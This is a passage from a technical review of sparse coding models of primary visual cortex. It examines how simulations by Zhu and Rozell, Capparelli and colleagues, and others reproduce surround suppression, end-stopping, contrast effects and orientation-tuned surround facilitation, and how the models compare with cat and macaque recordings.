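| 1,000 | 1.2 s | 1.31 | 0 | 1 |

The long bar silences the unit completely, but only after 96 steps. An experimenter who stopped at 25 steps would report partial suppression.

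The full model behaved similarly. With 25 steps per frame, the distribution of suppression indices across the 72 units resembled that in recordings from cats, with many units showing little suppression. When Zhu and Rozell let the responses reach steady state and changed nothing else, far more units were completely suppressed than physiologists report. They write that a conventional solver or a faster time constant would also make the effects too strong, although individual units would often still show them.

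### One setting or several?

Zhu and Rozell tuned the parameters once and kept them for every experiment in the main text, which is good evidence that no effect needs its own λ. It is weaker evidence that sparse coding explains how strongly each effect appears across a population, because the best match to the cat data comes from a network that has not finished minimising its cost function. Zhu and Rozell similarly say that the sparse coding objective is enough to produce the effects, but that the quantitative fit also requires the LCA with biological time constants.

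Zhu and Rozell use a time constant of 12 milliseconds, near the bottom of the physiological range they give, 10 to 100 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, a 30-millisecond frame would last less than a third of one time constant, and the code would be much further from the minimum. If the distribution of suppression indices guided the original tuning, its agreement with the cat data is a fit rather than a prediction.

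In the supporting material, they change the settings to account for animal studies that seem to conflict. One study of 105 macaque cells found that large gratings suppressed most of them, unlike in the cat study. The model gave a similar majority after they both lowered λ to 0.05 and lengthened the run to 1,000 steps. The main text describes these settings as encouraging more sparsity, while the figure caption calls them lower sparsity. Both descriptions are partly right, since the smaller λ penalises activity less but the longer run brings the code closer to its sparse minimum. Another study found that a grating around the receptive field increased the responses of cat cells when the central grating had low contrast, and a simulated unit showed the same effect with λ at 0.1.

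Zhu and Rozell speculate that different values of λ could stand for different species or depths of anaesthesia. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the simulations give it little support, because a model with an adjustable λ and run length can match many results after the fact. There may also be a simpler explanation. Capparelli, Pawelzik and Ernst (2019), in *Constrained inference in sparse coding reproduces contextual effects*, note that even experiments with similar stimuli have produced conflicting results on facilitation. They suggest that differences in stimulus size, contrast or spatial frequency may be responsible, or that the cells themselves may be specialised. Contrast is especially hard to distinguish from λ because, under the scaling rule, a model with λ at 0.05 behaves like the standard model shown stimuli of ten times the contrast. An apparent difference in λ between two studies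 could therefore be a difference in effective contrast.

A fairer test would keep λ fixed and give the model each laboratory's own stimuli. If disagreements remained, the modeller could set λ from one effect in a given species and then predict the others without changing it. Recording the same cells under different levels of anaesthesia would be better still, because one change in λ should then shift several effects together.

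### How these experiments go wrong

Edge effects are the hardest problem to avoid. The model's visual field and the largest grating are both 16 pixels wide, so a unit with a large field has little surround left to stimulate. A unit near the edge also has competitors on only one side. The warning signs are size tuning curves that are still rising at the largest diameter, and suppression that varies with distance from the edge. Zhu and Rozell found less suppression in units with larger fields, and acknowledge that the limited stimulus size may contribute. Larger patches would help, but learning a heavily overcomplete dictionary for them takes a lot of computation. Kenyon (2015) described a convolutional LCA, which repeats one set of elements at closely spaced positions across the image. This moves the edge away from the recorded units, but it also makes the dictionary many times more overcomplete,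 so a change in suppression could have either cause.

Selecting units can bias the results even when the experimenter never looks at their responses. The 72 units are 7% of the learned elements, and choosing well-localised patterns favours small fields. Small fields are associated with strong suppression in this model, so the distribution of suppression would probably be different in the full population. The orientation statistics leave out another five units, whose small fields had only one sign and hardly any orientation tuning. The experimenter can check for this bias by relaxing the selection rule and seeing whether the distribution changes.

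Skipping a preprocessing step on the stimuli produces errors that can be mistaken for biological effects. Whitening strengthens fine gratings relative to coarse ones. If its gain is proportional to spatial frequency, a grating at 2 radians per pixel comes out four times as strong as one at 0.5. Without whitening, the search would favour coarser gratings, and the best frequencies would cluster at the low end of the range. The overall scale of the stimuli also matters. Before whitening, a grating with a contrast of 0.05 that fills a 16 by 16 patch has a vector length of about 0.28. The drive to an element of length 1 cannot exceed that, so with λ at 0.5 every unit would be silent. Zhu and Rozell measured responses at this contrast, which implies that their preprocessing made the stimuli stronger. Anyone repeating the experiment needs to match that scale, and a population that falls silent at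 low contrast suggests a mismatch.

The last common mistake is to treat an unconverged code as the optimal one. A partial response after 25 steps may be a real prediction of the LCA with a particular time constant, but not of the sparse coding objective. For any static stimulus, the optimality conditions provide a direct check of convergence, and doubling the number of steps provides a cruder one. The same caution applies to methods that use a trained network to guess the coefficients in one pass. *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026) addresses how to combine such guesses with recurrent refinement. Without enough refinement, a nonclassical effect may be missing only because the guess was poor.

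## Testing end-stopping and surround suppression

Modellers test for end-stopping or surround suppression by varying only the size of a unit's best stimulus and checking whether the response falls as the stimulus grows. It is easy to find one unit that behaves this way, but harder to show that the units of a learned dictionary do so about as often and as strongly as neurons in V1.

### The first demonstration

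Lee and colleagues first demonstrated these effects in 2006, as an application of their faster algorithm. Speed mattered because the effects depend on overlap between dictionary elements, and heavily overcomplete dictionaries took too long to learn with older methods. The new algorithm took about two hours to learn 1,024 elements of 14 by 14 pixels, which is about five times as many elements as the 196 pixels in each patch. Gradient descent had not produced reasonable elements after 24 hours.

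For the length test, the researchers generated bars at random orientations and lengths, kept the units that at least one bar activated strongly, and found the bar that activated each unit most. They then varied that bar's length from 1 pixel to the longest the patch allowed, ran inference at each length, and divided the unit's coefficient by its maximum. In many units, the coefficient fell well below its peak once the bar was longer than the unit's preferred length. They published the response curves but did not count the end-stopped units.

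In the second test, the researchers picked 50 units at random, found the best bar for each, and checked that the unit was among the most active for that bar. They then added light in the surround, in line with the bar. This lowered the response of 42 units, 13 of them by more than 10%.

Only 26% of the sampled units show a clear effect, a drop of more than 10%. The simulation has no noise, so a drop of any size counts as suppression. The search for the best bar also makes a drop more likely, because if more light at the ends could raise the response, the search would probably have chosen a longer bar. Even a linear-nonlinear unit would respond slightly less if its filter had faint negative weights beyond the ends of the bar. The 29 units with drops of 10% or less are therefore weak evidence for competition.

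Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002), in *Nature and Interaction of Signals From the Receptive Field Center and Surround*, found suppression of more than 10% in 260 of 305 macaque neurons (85%). They used large gratings, which extend beyond the receptive field on every side and should recruit more competitors than light at the ends of a bar. The two percentages are not directly comparable, and Lee and colleagues described their result only as qualitative agreement.

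### Splitting the response into parts

Zhu and Rozell modelled their length test on a recording of a cat simple cell that Rose had published in 1977. They show one unit whose response rises and falls with bar length much as the cell's does. Because the bars were static and the network ran to its steady state, they could split the response exactly into its parts. For an active unit,

response = feedforward drive + recurrent excitation − recurrent inhibition − λ

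Recurrent inhibition is the summed activity of units that overlap positively with the recorded unit, each weighted by its overlap. Recurrent excitation is the same sum over units with negative overlap, counted as a positive number. Recurrent excitation contributed little in the unit they examined. As in the four-pixel example, the feedforward drive levelled off while recurrent inhibition kept rising.

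The drop in this unit's response must come from competition with other units, because its drive levels off without falling as the bar grows. If the learned element had negative weights beyond its visible ends, the drive itself would fall, and a linear-nonlinear unit with the same filter would show end-stopping without any competition.

Zhu and Rozell also mapped the sources of the competition at several bar lengths, drawing the position and orientation of every unit whose overlap multiplied by its activity exceeded 0.1. For long bars, the inhibition came mostly from units whose elements overlap the recorded unit's element and lie along the same line. These elements describe a long bar better than the recorded unit's element does. The cutoff could hide part of the competition, because ten units contributing 0.05 each would together subtract 0.5 from the response, as much as λ does, without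 appearing on the map.

This is good evidence for the mechanism in one unit. Zhu and Rozell report that some other units are end-stopped but not how many, so the frequency can't be compared with recordings. They did not split the response to gratings in the same way, because a drifting grating keeps changing while the network is still settling, but they presume that surround suppression arises from similar interactions.

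### Measuring suppression with a grating

The grating-size test replaces the bar with a circular patch of drifting grating. Cavanaugh and colleagues first found each neuron's best orientation, spatial frequency and drift speed. They centred the patch on the receptive field and showed it at eight or nine diameters, from 0.15 to 15.7 degrees of visual angle. For most neurons they also showed a ring of grating with a fixed outer edge and moved its inner edge outwards until the neuron stopped responding. The ring test shows where a grating no longer drives the neuron by itself, which cannot be determined from a size tuning curve alone.

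Zhu and Rozell varied the patch's diameter from 1 to 16 pixels in steps of 1, at contrasts from 0.05 to 0.5. When the patch just covers the unit's element, that element fits it well. A larger patch continues the same stripes past the element's edges. Other elements with a similar orientation, either larger or slightly displaced, then fit the stripes better, and their units take over part of the reconstruction. This probably causes surround suppression in the model. It also suggests that the surround's orientation should matter, which needs a separate test.

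The suppression index turns each size tuning curve into one number:

suppression index = 1 − suppressed response / peak response

A unit whose response falls from 10 to 4 has an index of 0.6. Laboratories differ in what they count as the suppressed response. Zhu and Rozell use the lowest response at any diameter beyond the peak, while Cavanaugh and colleagues use the level where the response settles for large patches. The two definitions agree if the response falls and stays down, but Zhu and Rozell point out that it sometimes recovers slightly at the largest sizes, both in recordings and in their model. If the response in the example rises back to 6, the index is 0.6 by the first definition and 0.4 by the second. Choosing the lowest of several noisy measurements also inflates the index in real recordings, but not in a simulation without noise.

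At 25 steps per frame, the model resembles the cat data that Walker and colleagues published in 2000. The indices have a large peak near zero and are spread fairly evenly among the suppressed cells.

### Why the preferred size grows at low contrast

A neuron's preferred size is the stimulus diameter that evokes its largest response. In many V1 neurons, the preferred size increases when contrast falls. A linear-nonlinear model whose output always rises with its input cannot reproduce this, because changing the contrast multiplies the drive at every diameter by the same factor and so doesn't change the preferred size.

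Zhu and Rozell suggest that competing units respond less at low contrast and so suppress the unit less, which lets its response keep growing with patch size. This is only part of the explanation, since the unit's own drive shrinks too. If λ were zero and the solution unique, dividing the contrast by five would divide every coefficient by five and leave the preferred size unchanged. The shift in preferred size therefore depends on λ, which stays the same while all the drives shrink.

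Two units are enough to show this. Suppose their overlap is 0.7, λ is 0.1, and the drives at a contrast of 1 are those in the table. At a contrast of 0.2, all the drives are a fifth as large.

| Patch | Unit's drive at contrast 1 | Competitor's drive at contrast 1 | Unit's response at contrast 1 | Unit's response at contrast 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.060 |
| Medium | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.086 |
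| Large | 1.05 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 0.024 |

The unit prefers the small patch at high contrast and the medium patch at low contrast. At high contrast, enlarging the patch from small to medium raises the unit's drive minus λ from 0.70 to 0.90, but the competitor reaches an activity of 0.33 and cancels that gain. At low contrast, the same enlargement raises the unit's drive minus λ from 0.06 to 0.10, a much larger proportional increase. The competitor reaches only 0.02, so the unit's response still increases.

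In this example, the suppression index also changes with contrast, from 0.50 at high contrast to 0.73 at low contrast. Competition with a threshold can therefore change the index as well as the preferred size. Whether the index stays constant across a population depends on the drives and overlaps of the learned elements, so that needs a separate check.

### Comparing the population with recordings

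Zhu and Rozell compared both contrast effects with Sceniak and colleagues' 1999 recordings from macaque neurons. In the model, low contrast was 0.05 and high contrast was 0.5.

| Measure | Model | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in suppression index between low and high contrast | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Mean ratio of preferred size at low contrast to preferred size at high contrast | 1.16 | about 2.3 |

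The first pair of numbers agrees well, but a mean difference near zero is limited evidence that individual units keep the same index, because increases in some units can cancel decreases in others. Units without suppression at either contrast also contribute a difference of exactly zero, and the model has many units with little suppression. The spread of the differences is a better measure of how much the index changes in individual units.

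It is also unclear whether V1 neurons in general behave this way. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* (2025) treats stronger suppression at higher contrast as a property of V1 that a model should reproduce. In that network, which is based on a different account of cortical circuits, the mean suppression index rises from near zero at low contrast to much higher values at high contrast. If V1 neurons usually show this increase, a contrast-invariant index counts against the sparse coding model.

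The second pair of numbers shows a real discrepancy. The model's preferred size grows, as it does in the recordings, but by 16% on average rather than 130%. Other recordings make the gap larger. Kapadia, Westheimer and Gilbert (1999), in *Dynamics of spatial summation in primary visual cortex of alert monkeys*, found that the excitatory receptive field was on average four times as long at low contrast as at high contrast. Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz (2012), in *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics*, reported that cat and monkey studies found average growth by a factor of 2.3 to 4. Their own model, which also takes its parameters from natural scenes, shows similar growth.

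Zhu and Rozell give three possible reasons for the shortfall, one of which is a difference in measurement. They took the size from the peak of the tuning curve, whereas Sceniak and colleagues took it from a fitted curve made from two Gaussians, one for the centre and one for the surround. The choice of curve matters. Cavanaugh and colleagues fitted a ratio of two Gaussians and could account for the growth by changing only the Gaussians' relative strengths, not their sizes. It would be easy to test this explanation by fitting Sceniak and colleagues' curve to the model's responses, but until someone does, we can't know how much of the gap it explains.

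Another possible reason is contrast saturation. A real neuron's firing rate stops rising at high contrast, while the model's coefficients keep growing. Zhu and Rozell expect that saturation would reduce the preferred size at high contrast and so increase the ratio. This depends on where the saturation occurs. If it were applied to each unit's final output, as a curve that rises and then flattens gradually, the peak would stay at the same diameter. If the input saturated before reaching the network, the difference between low and high contrast would shrink, which would probably reduce the ratio. To increase the ratio, saturation would have to change the balance between a unit and its competitors, for example through the cost function, and the paper does not test this.

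The last reason is biased sampling, which has some support. If physiologists leave out neurons with little suppression, and those neurons also change their preferred size less, the published average change will be too high. *Effect of Contrast on Visual Spatial Summation in Different Cell Categories* (2015) reports excluding 40 of 154 cat neurons for lack of surround suppression, and another 4 for poor curve fits, before analysing the effect of contrast. Zhu and Rozell also cite work by Song and Li, who found that as many as 40% of cat V1 neurons have a preferred length that does not change with contrast.

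Sampling bias could explain part of the gap, but a rough calculation shows that it would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If 40% of neurons had a ratio of 1 and the rest averaged 2.3, the overall mean would be 1.78. For a mean of 1.16, about seven in eight neurons would need a ratio of 1.

The small patch may matter more than any of these. The largest grating is 16 pixels wide, so a unit with a preferred diameter of 7 pixels or more at high contrast could not reach a ratio of 2.3. The 1-pixel steps are also coarse for effects this small, since a shift from 6 to 7 pixels gives a ratio of 1.17. Repeating the test with larger patches and finer steps would show whether the model predicts such weak growth.

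### Larger elements and the edge of the patch

In the model, units with larger dictionary elements show less suppression. Zhu and Rozell report a correlation of −0.89 between element size and the suppression index at high contrast, so a linear relationship with size accounts for about 79% (0.89²) of the variation in the index.

They suggest that large elements escape suppression because they are scarce. When a grating extends beyond the small elements, few large ones are available to reconstruct it, so each is more likely to be used. They knew of no study that had measured this correlation between size and suppression in V1, but two sets of recordings are consistent with it. Sceniak and colleagues found in 2001 that cortical layers with larger receptive fields tend to have weaker suppression. In 2011, Liu and colleagues found smaller receptive fields in suppressed neurons than in neurons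 whose responses level off or keep rising.

The edge effects described earlier could produce the same correlation. In the recordings by Cavanaugh and colleagues, the surround was on average 3.2 times as wide as the region over which the response grows. If the same ratio held in the model, a 16-pixel grating could cover the full surround only for units with a preferred diameter of 5 pixels or less. For larger units, the test would stop before suppression reached full strength. The dictionary also contains no elements wider than the patch, so the largest units lack larger competitors that might suppress them.

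Physiologists face the first of these problems too. In 123 of the 305 neurons that Cavanaugh and colleagues analysed, suppression had not levelled off at the largest grating. A fairer comparison would measure every unit at the same multiple of its preferred diameter. At twice that diameter, for instance, the existing patch could fit gratings for units that prefer diameters of up to 8 pixels. If the correlation largely disappeared among these units, grating size would be its likely cause.

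This would still not supply the missing large competitors, which require a model with a larger visual field. Capparelli and colleagues enlarge the grating beyond one input field into the neighbouring ones. They show one unit whose response falls with size and another whose response levels off, so both types of curve can occur when the stimulus extends beyond a single patch. Two example units are too few to show whether the second type occurs mainly in large elements.

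### Natural scenes

In 2000, Vinje and Gallant recorded V1 neurons while showing naturalistic stimuli that covered either the classical receptive field alone or both the field and its surround. According to Sachdev and colleagues, including the surround increased the neurons' lifetime sparseness, meaning that each neuron responded strongly to a smaller share of the stimuli. Haider and colleagues later combined a similar test with recordings of inhibitory currents.

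Del Giorno and colleagues imitated these experiments by showing natural movies to their model through masks one, two and three times as wide as the classical receptive field. For an example unit, they compared its responses under the narrowest and widest masks and marked each frame as suppressed, facilitated or unchanged. Across the population, lifetime sparseness increased when the mask widened from one to two times the width of the receptive field, as in the recordings.

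The result is not obviously built into the model. The cost function penalises total activity for each image separately, and a population can have few active units for each image even if some of those units respond to almost every image.

An increase in lifetime sparseness does not by itself show competition, though. One common measure, apart from a correction for the number of stimuli, is

1 − (mean response)² / (mean squared response)

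If a unit responds to four frames with 4, 2, 2 and 0, its sparseness is 0.33. Halving every response does not change it. Subtracting 1 from each response, with a floor at zero, gives 3, 1, 1 and 0 and raises the sparseness to 0.43. A wider mask could therefore increase sparseness just by adding a constant amount of inhibition, regardless of which elements fit the scene.

The frame-by-frame comparison is therefore more useful. Constant inhibition can lower a response or leave it at zero, but cannot raise it. In sparse coding, whether the surround raises or lowers a response depends on which other elements it activates. A good test would check whether strong suppression occurs in the frames where the wider scene activates overlapping competitors. Del Giorno and colleagues do not report this comparison, so their result is stronger evidence for the general effect with natural scenes than for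 the specific mechanism.

### What counts as a pass

One well-chosen unit shows that a model can produce an effect, but this is a weak test when the dictionary is large. If only one unit in twenty had a particular kind of tuning curve, a modeller who sampled 72 units at random would have a more than 97% chance of finding at least one. Physiologists also choose their example neurons, so a close match between two published curves may mostly be a result of how both groups selected their examples.

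The model should reproduce the distribution of the effect across a population, including the neurons that do not show it, and not just the mean. A population in which every unit has a suppression index of 0.5 has the same mean as one in which half the units have no suppression and half are completely suppressed, but the two would suggest very different circuits. The comparison also has to apply the same exclusions to model units and recorded neurons. Dropping every model unit with an index below 0.1, as the 2015 cat study did with its neurons, would remove most of the peak near zero that makes the model resemble the earlier cat data.

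Zhu and Rozell describe the match between the distributions as qualitative. A statistical test would be more objective, but it would have limited power with samples this small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With 72 model units and the 105 neurons in one of the macaque samples they discuss, it would reject a match at the usual 5% level only if that gap reached about 21 percentage points. Failing to find a difference would therefore be weak evidence of agreement. Recording from more of the 1,024 learned elements would help only until the number of neurons limited the test's power.

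Relationships between measurements provide a stricter test than the distribution of a single measurement. A modeller can adjust λ or the number of steps until the distribution of suppression indices looks right, but the adjusted model must still predict which neurons have high indices. The correlation between suppression and element size is a good one to test because physiologists already measure receptive field size and suppression in the same neurons. The model would fail this test if neurons with large receptive fields were just as suppressed as those with small ones, even when the gratings were large enough to cover the whole surround.

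## Testing the surround's orientation and distance

If surround suppression comes from competing units that fit the stimulus better, the suppression should depend on what the surround contains as well as on its size. Experimenters test this by covering the classical receptive field with a circular grating at the neuron's best orientation, adding a ring of grating around it, and rotating only the ring.

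### The centre-plus-ring experiment

The ring must not overlap the classical receptive field, or it will drive the neuron directly. In *Selectivity and Spatial Distribution of Signals From the Receptive Field Surround*, Cavanaugh, Bair and Movshon (2002) measured two diameters for each macaque neuron. One was the diameter of the smallest patch that evoked at least 95% of the neuron's maximum response. The other was the smallest inner diameter at which a surrounding ring evoked no more than 5% of that maximum. The centre grating filled the first diameter, and the ring began at whichever diameter was larger.

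In 34 neurons, a ring that matched the neuron's preferred orientation and direction of drift lowered the response by about 40% on average. A parallel ring drifting the opposite way suppressed the response about half as much, and perpendicular rings suppressed it least. The suppression was slightly less selective for orientation than the neuron's response to the centre grating.

Studies disagree about whether a perpendicular ring can raise the response. *Spatial Organization and Magnitude of Orientation Contrast Interactions in Primate V1* reports such facilitation in 63% of cells. In a further test of 60 neurons, Cavanaugh and colleagues found that perpendicular rings had no average effect when the centre had high contrast, although some cells responded a little more. They suggest that much of the facilitation in other studies comes from rings that encroach on the edge of the receptive field,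 where light alone excites the neuron too weakly to make it fire.

### What overlap predicts

The overlap between two striped elements depends on their angle and their distance. Suppose that each element is a grating that fades out from its centre as a round bell curve, with a standard deviation σ of half a stripe cycle. If two such elements share a position and phase and differ in orientation by an angle θ, their overlap is very nearly

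exp(−π² sin²(θ/2)) + exp(−π² cos²(θ/2))

This gives 1 at 0 degrees, 0.52 at 30 degrees, 0.09 at 60 degrees and 0.01 at 90 degrees. If the elements are parallel and their stripes line up, but their centres are a distance d apart, the overlap is exp(−d²/4σ²). That is 0.37 at 2σ and 0.02 at 4σ, where 4σ is roughly the visible width of one element.

A parallel ring therefore activates units that overlap the recorded unit, and a perpendicular ring mostly activates units that do not. Zhu and Rozell give the same explanation for surround orientation tuning in their model.

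Facilitation takes one more step. In the following example, λ is 0.1 and three units matter: the recorded unit, a parallel competitor that overlaps it by 0.5, and a perpendicular unit that does not overlap it but overlaps the competitor by 0.3. A centre grating that just covers the recorded unit's element gives it a drive of 1 and the competitor a drive of 0.5. A slightly larger centre raises only the competitor's drive, to 0.8. The parallel ring adds 0.6 to the competitor's drive, and the perpendicular ring gives the perpendicular unit a drive of 0.8. The recorded unit's responses are then:

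| Centre grating | No ring | Parallel ring | Perpendicular ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just covers the element | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Slightly larger | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

With the smaller centre, the competitor is silent until the parallel ring appears, so the perpendicular ring has no suppression to remove. The larger centre activates the competitor even without a ring. The perpendicular unit then suppresses the competitor, and the recorded unit's response recovers by 19%, an effect physiologists call disinhibition. This happens only if the perpendicular unit subtracts more from the competitor's drive than the ring adds to it.

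Disinhibition can at most restore the response that the unit would give without competition, which is 0.90 here. If a perpendicular ring raised the response above the peak of the unit's size tuning curve, that would need another explanation, such as active units with negative overlap or a ring that drives the unit directly.

One macaque result is harder to derive from pairwise overlap. When Cavanaugh and colleagues turned the centre grating away from the neuron's preferred orientation, the most suppressive ring usually matched the orientation of the centre grating, not the neuron's preferred orientation. Sparse coding could produce this because elements that fit the centre and ring together would become more active. But the recorded unit would overlap less with those elements, so the outcome depends on the dictionary. Zhu and Rozell always kept the centre at the preferred orientation, so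 they did not test whether their model reproduces this result.

### Facilitation in the simulated units

Zhu and Rozell used a ring 2 pixels thick, with its phase locked to the centre grating. In their example unit, a parallel ring suppressed the response most and a perpendicular ring had almost no effect. When they increased the centre's radius by one pixel, nearly perpendicular rings raised the unit's response above its response to the centre alone. A macaque cell showed the same change. Zhu and Rozell suggested disinhibition and excitation between units as possible causes of facilitation, but did not determine which one caused it here.

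For each unit in the population, they divided the highest response at any ring orientation by the response to the centre alone. A ratio above 1 means that at least one ring orientation facilitated the unit. The median was 1.15 at high contrast and 1.31 at low contrast, compared with 1.44 and 1.71 in a macaque study. Facilitation is stronger at low contrast in both, but the model's median increase over the centre-alone response is only about a third to a half as large.

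Noise in the recordings could explain some of this gap, because it inflates this ratio as it does the suppression index. If an experimenter tested eight ring orientations and each measured response had a random error of 10%, a neuron unaffected by the ring would still have an average ratio of about 1.14. Weak responses to low-contrast gratings usually have larger relative errors, which could also exaggerate the effect of contrast. Comparing responses at one orientation chosen in advance would remove the bias.

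The trend is also in dispute. Cavanaugh and colleagues found fewer cases of perpendicular facilitation when they lowered the centre's contrast, because the perpendicular ring became more suppressive. They kept the ring at high contrast, so a difference in surround contrast might explain the conflict. Until someone tests the model on both sets of stimuli, its agreement with one macaque study is modest evidence.

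Zhu and Rozell tested some combinations of centre and ring contrast in single units. Suppression was greatest for a parallel ring at high contrast. Parallel rings suppressed more than perpendicular ones most clearly when the centre also had high contrast. Both results match the macaque neurons they used for comparison.

### How far the surround reaches

The basic model's main limit is distance, because units whose elements do not overlap cannot compete directly. *Circuits and Mechanisms for Surround Modulation in Visual Cortex* (Angelucci, Bijanzadeh and colleagues, 2017) reports that in primates, stimuli 12.5 degrees or more from the centre of a V1 neuron's receptive field can change its response.

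Angelucci and colleagues divide the surround into a near surround, which is the extra area that the neuron's preferred stimulus covers at low contrast, and a far surround beyond it. Suppression from the near surround is stronger and more selective for orientation than suppression from the far surround. They attribute near-surround suppression to several pathways, including horizontal connections, which run sideways within V1 and cover two to three times the diameter of the receptive field. Horizontal connections are too short to span the far surround, but feedback connections from the higher visual areas V2, V3 and MT cover about 5, 10 and 25 times the receptive field's diameter.

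Some surround effects may still be short-range. *Extraclassical receptive field phenomena & short-range connectivity in V1* models surround suppression in layer 4C using only short connections and input from the thalamus, the relay between eye and cortex. Layer 4C has no long horizontal connections and receives no feedback from higher areas. Angelucci and colleagues report that its surrounds are also smaller, weaker and not tuned for orientation. The basic sparse coding model is therefore a plausible account of suppression from close to the receptive field, but how much more it can explain is an open question.

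Zhu and Rozell suggest that indirect competition, as in disinhibition, could in principle have effects beyond the range of direct overlap. They note that testing this would require a larger visual field.

A simple calculation suggests that the influence would fade quickly with distance. For a long row of active units in which each overlaps only its two nearest neighbours, by 0.4, the inverse of the overlap matrix gives the effect of extra drive to one unit on the rest. This effect halves and reverses sign with each step along the row. For the striped elements above, an overlap of 0.4 means a spacing of about half an element's width, so an influence from three widths away takes six steps and falls to 1/64 of its original strength.

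Sparseness makes such chains even less reliable, because a silent unit passes nothing on. Their effects also alternate in sign, whereas the far surround mostly suppresses. Angelucci and colleagues argue that chains of horizontal connections in the cortex are also too slow to explain far-surround suppression that begins within 10 to 30 milliseconds of the neuron's response. These connections conduct at 0.1 to 0.3 metres per second in the upper layers, while feedback axons conduct about ten times faster. Indirect competition may well explain some facilitation near the receptive field, but it is a poor explanation for the far surround.

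### Connecting neighbouring patches

A larger visual field would allow longer elements, which would overlap over greater distances. Capparelli and colleagues reject this solution because real V1 neurons receive direct input from only a small region. A long bar should instead activate several short elements, with connections that depend on how often those elements occur together.

Their model divides the image into two neighbouring patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses the same 1,024 elements for each. Every element has two coefficients per patch, one in a population a and one in a population b:

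b(left) = a(left) + C a(right)

b(right) = a(right) + Cᵀ a(left)

The reconstruction of each patch is Φb. Each entry of the matrix C is the amount that an element in one patch contributes to the coefficient of an element in the other. If a horizontal edge on the left usually continues on the right, the corresponding entry should be positive. If every entry is zero, b equals a and the model reduces to two separate sparse codes.

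The cost function adds the squared errors of both patches, a penalty on the total activity in a, and a penalty on the entries of C. Connections can reduce the activity penalty because it doesn't include b. Suppose a bar crosses both patches and needs one element in each, with a coefficient of 1 in b. Without C, the total activity in a is 2. If the entry linking the two elements is 0.5, each coefficient in a only needs to be 2/3, because 2/3 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1. Total activity in a falls to 1.33, and b stays the same.

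Capparelli and colleagues trained the model on pairs of patches from 672 photographs. They first learned the dictionary with C set to zero, then learned C with the dictionary fixed. The strongest connections linked elements of similar orientation, as horizontal connections do in animals. Among these, connections between end-to-end elements were on average 26% stronger than those between side-by-side elements. Elements tended to excite each other if their patterns matched at the shared border and inhibit each other if their patterns were opposite. Similar elements therefore often support each other across patches, although they compete within a patch.

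Inference raises a difficulty, because the exact equations for the left patch include pixels from the right patch. To keep each unit's image input local, Capparelli and colleagues replace those pixels with their reconstruction. This is an approximation, since a sparse reconstruction is never perfect. The resulting network extends the locally competitive algorithm. For each patch,

τ dh/dt = −h + Φᵀx − ΦᵀΦb + a

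τ dk/dt = −k + a + C a(neighbour)

where a is the part of h above λ and b is the positive part of k. (The right patch uses Cᵀ in place of C.) Population a receives the image, and b combines a with the long-range input. Population b then inhibits a through the overlaps in ΦᵀΦ. Once the activity settles, every active unit in a satisfies φᵢ · r = λ, the same condition as in the basic model, but the residual r now also excludes whatever the neighbouring patch has explained.

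### Results with long-range connections

Capparelli and colleagues tested 490 well-tuned units from eight separately trained copies of the model. In the grating-size test, they counted the units with little suppression (a suppression index below 0.1).

| | Share with a suppression index below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Cat neurons | 44% |
| Population a | 38% |
| Population a without C | 64% |

The long-range connections clearly increase suppression in population a and mostly reduce it in population b. Zhu and Rozell obtained a similar distribution for the same recordings without such connections, so the figures do not show that they are necessary to match the cat data. The two models differ in how long the network runs and how the experimenters selected units, and a different λ might also have closed the gap when C was removed.

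For the ring test, Capparelli and colleagues compared the model with three patterns from cat recordings. Some neurons are suppressed equally at every ring orientation. Others are suppressed most when the ring is parallel to the centre. The rest are suppressed most when the ring's orientation differs slightly from the centre's, and less when the two match. The model contains units of all three types. Its population averages also show the three patterns, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because they sorted the units by pattern before averaging them. The share of units in each group is a better basis for comparison.

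Long-range connections increased the maximum suppression among the orientation-tuned units of population a and produced strong facilitation in population b. Capparelli and colleagues suggest that two animal studies may have sampled different populations, which could explain why one found strong facilitation by perpendicular surrounds and the other found much less.

Parallel surrounds can facilitate too. Kapadia, Ito and colleagues (1995) found that a second bar outside the classical receptive field increased the responses of 42% of complex cells in monkey V1, and that the effect depended on the bar's position and orientation. In about 30% of cat cells, aligned surrounds facilitate the response to a faint centre and suppress the response to a strong one. Zhu and Rozell had to lower λ to get this facilitation. Capparelli and colleagues obtained the switch from facilitation to suppression without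 changing any parameters, by keeping a parallel ring at full contrast and raising the centre's contrast from 0.1 to 1. An example unit in population b made this switch, and across that population the share of suppressed units rose with the centre's contrast much as it did in the recordings, a trend that largely disappeared without C.

The equation for b suggests how this works. When the centre is faint, the unit's own activity in a is small and the input from the neighbouring patch makes up much of b. As the centre's contrast rises, that input matters less and competition within the patch matters more. The equation also implies that a positive long-range input could make a unit in b respond when the centre is blank. The ring would then not qualify as a surround stimulus, which by definition has no effect alone. The published contrast series starts at 0.1, so it does not test a blank centre.

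The population match also needs some caution, because Capparelli and colleagues counted any change above 1% as facilitation or suppression, and most recordings could not detect a change that small. In *Contrast response characteristics of long-range lateral interactions in cat striate cortex*, Chen, Kasamatsu and colleagues describe four contrast-dependent patterns in cats. The switch is only one of them. Another is the reverse, with suppression at low contrast and facilitation at high contrast. Counting units separately at each contrast cannot show whether the model contains all four.

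A more distinctive prediction is that a and b occupy different layers of the cortex and respond differently to context. *Contextual responses drive a unique laminar signature in human V1* (Heij, Raimondo and colleagues, 2025) found with high-resolution brain imaging that large surround stimuli activated the superficial and deep layers. This fits the idea that contextual input arrives in particular layers, but Capparelli and colleagues leave open which layers hold a and b. Recordings of single neurons in known layers would be a stronger test.

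### Feedback from a second layer

Feedback offers another way to connect units whose elements do not overlap. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2019), in *Sparse Deep Predictive Coding captures contour integration capabilities*, stacked two sparse coding layers, which they treat as V1 and V2. The second layer represents the coefficients of the first, and its elements cover about three times the width in the image. The cost for the first layer is

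½(error in reconstructing the image) + ½k(mismatch with the second layer's prediction) + λ(total activity)

where the error and the mismatch are both squared, and k sets the strength of the feedback. Two V1 units at opposite ends of a contour can now influence each other through a single V2 element that spans both.
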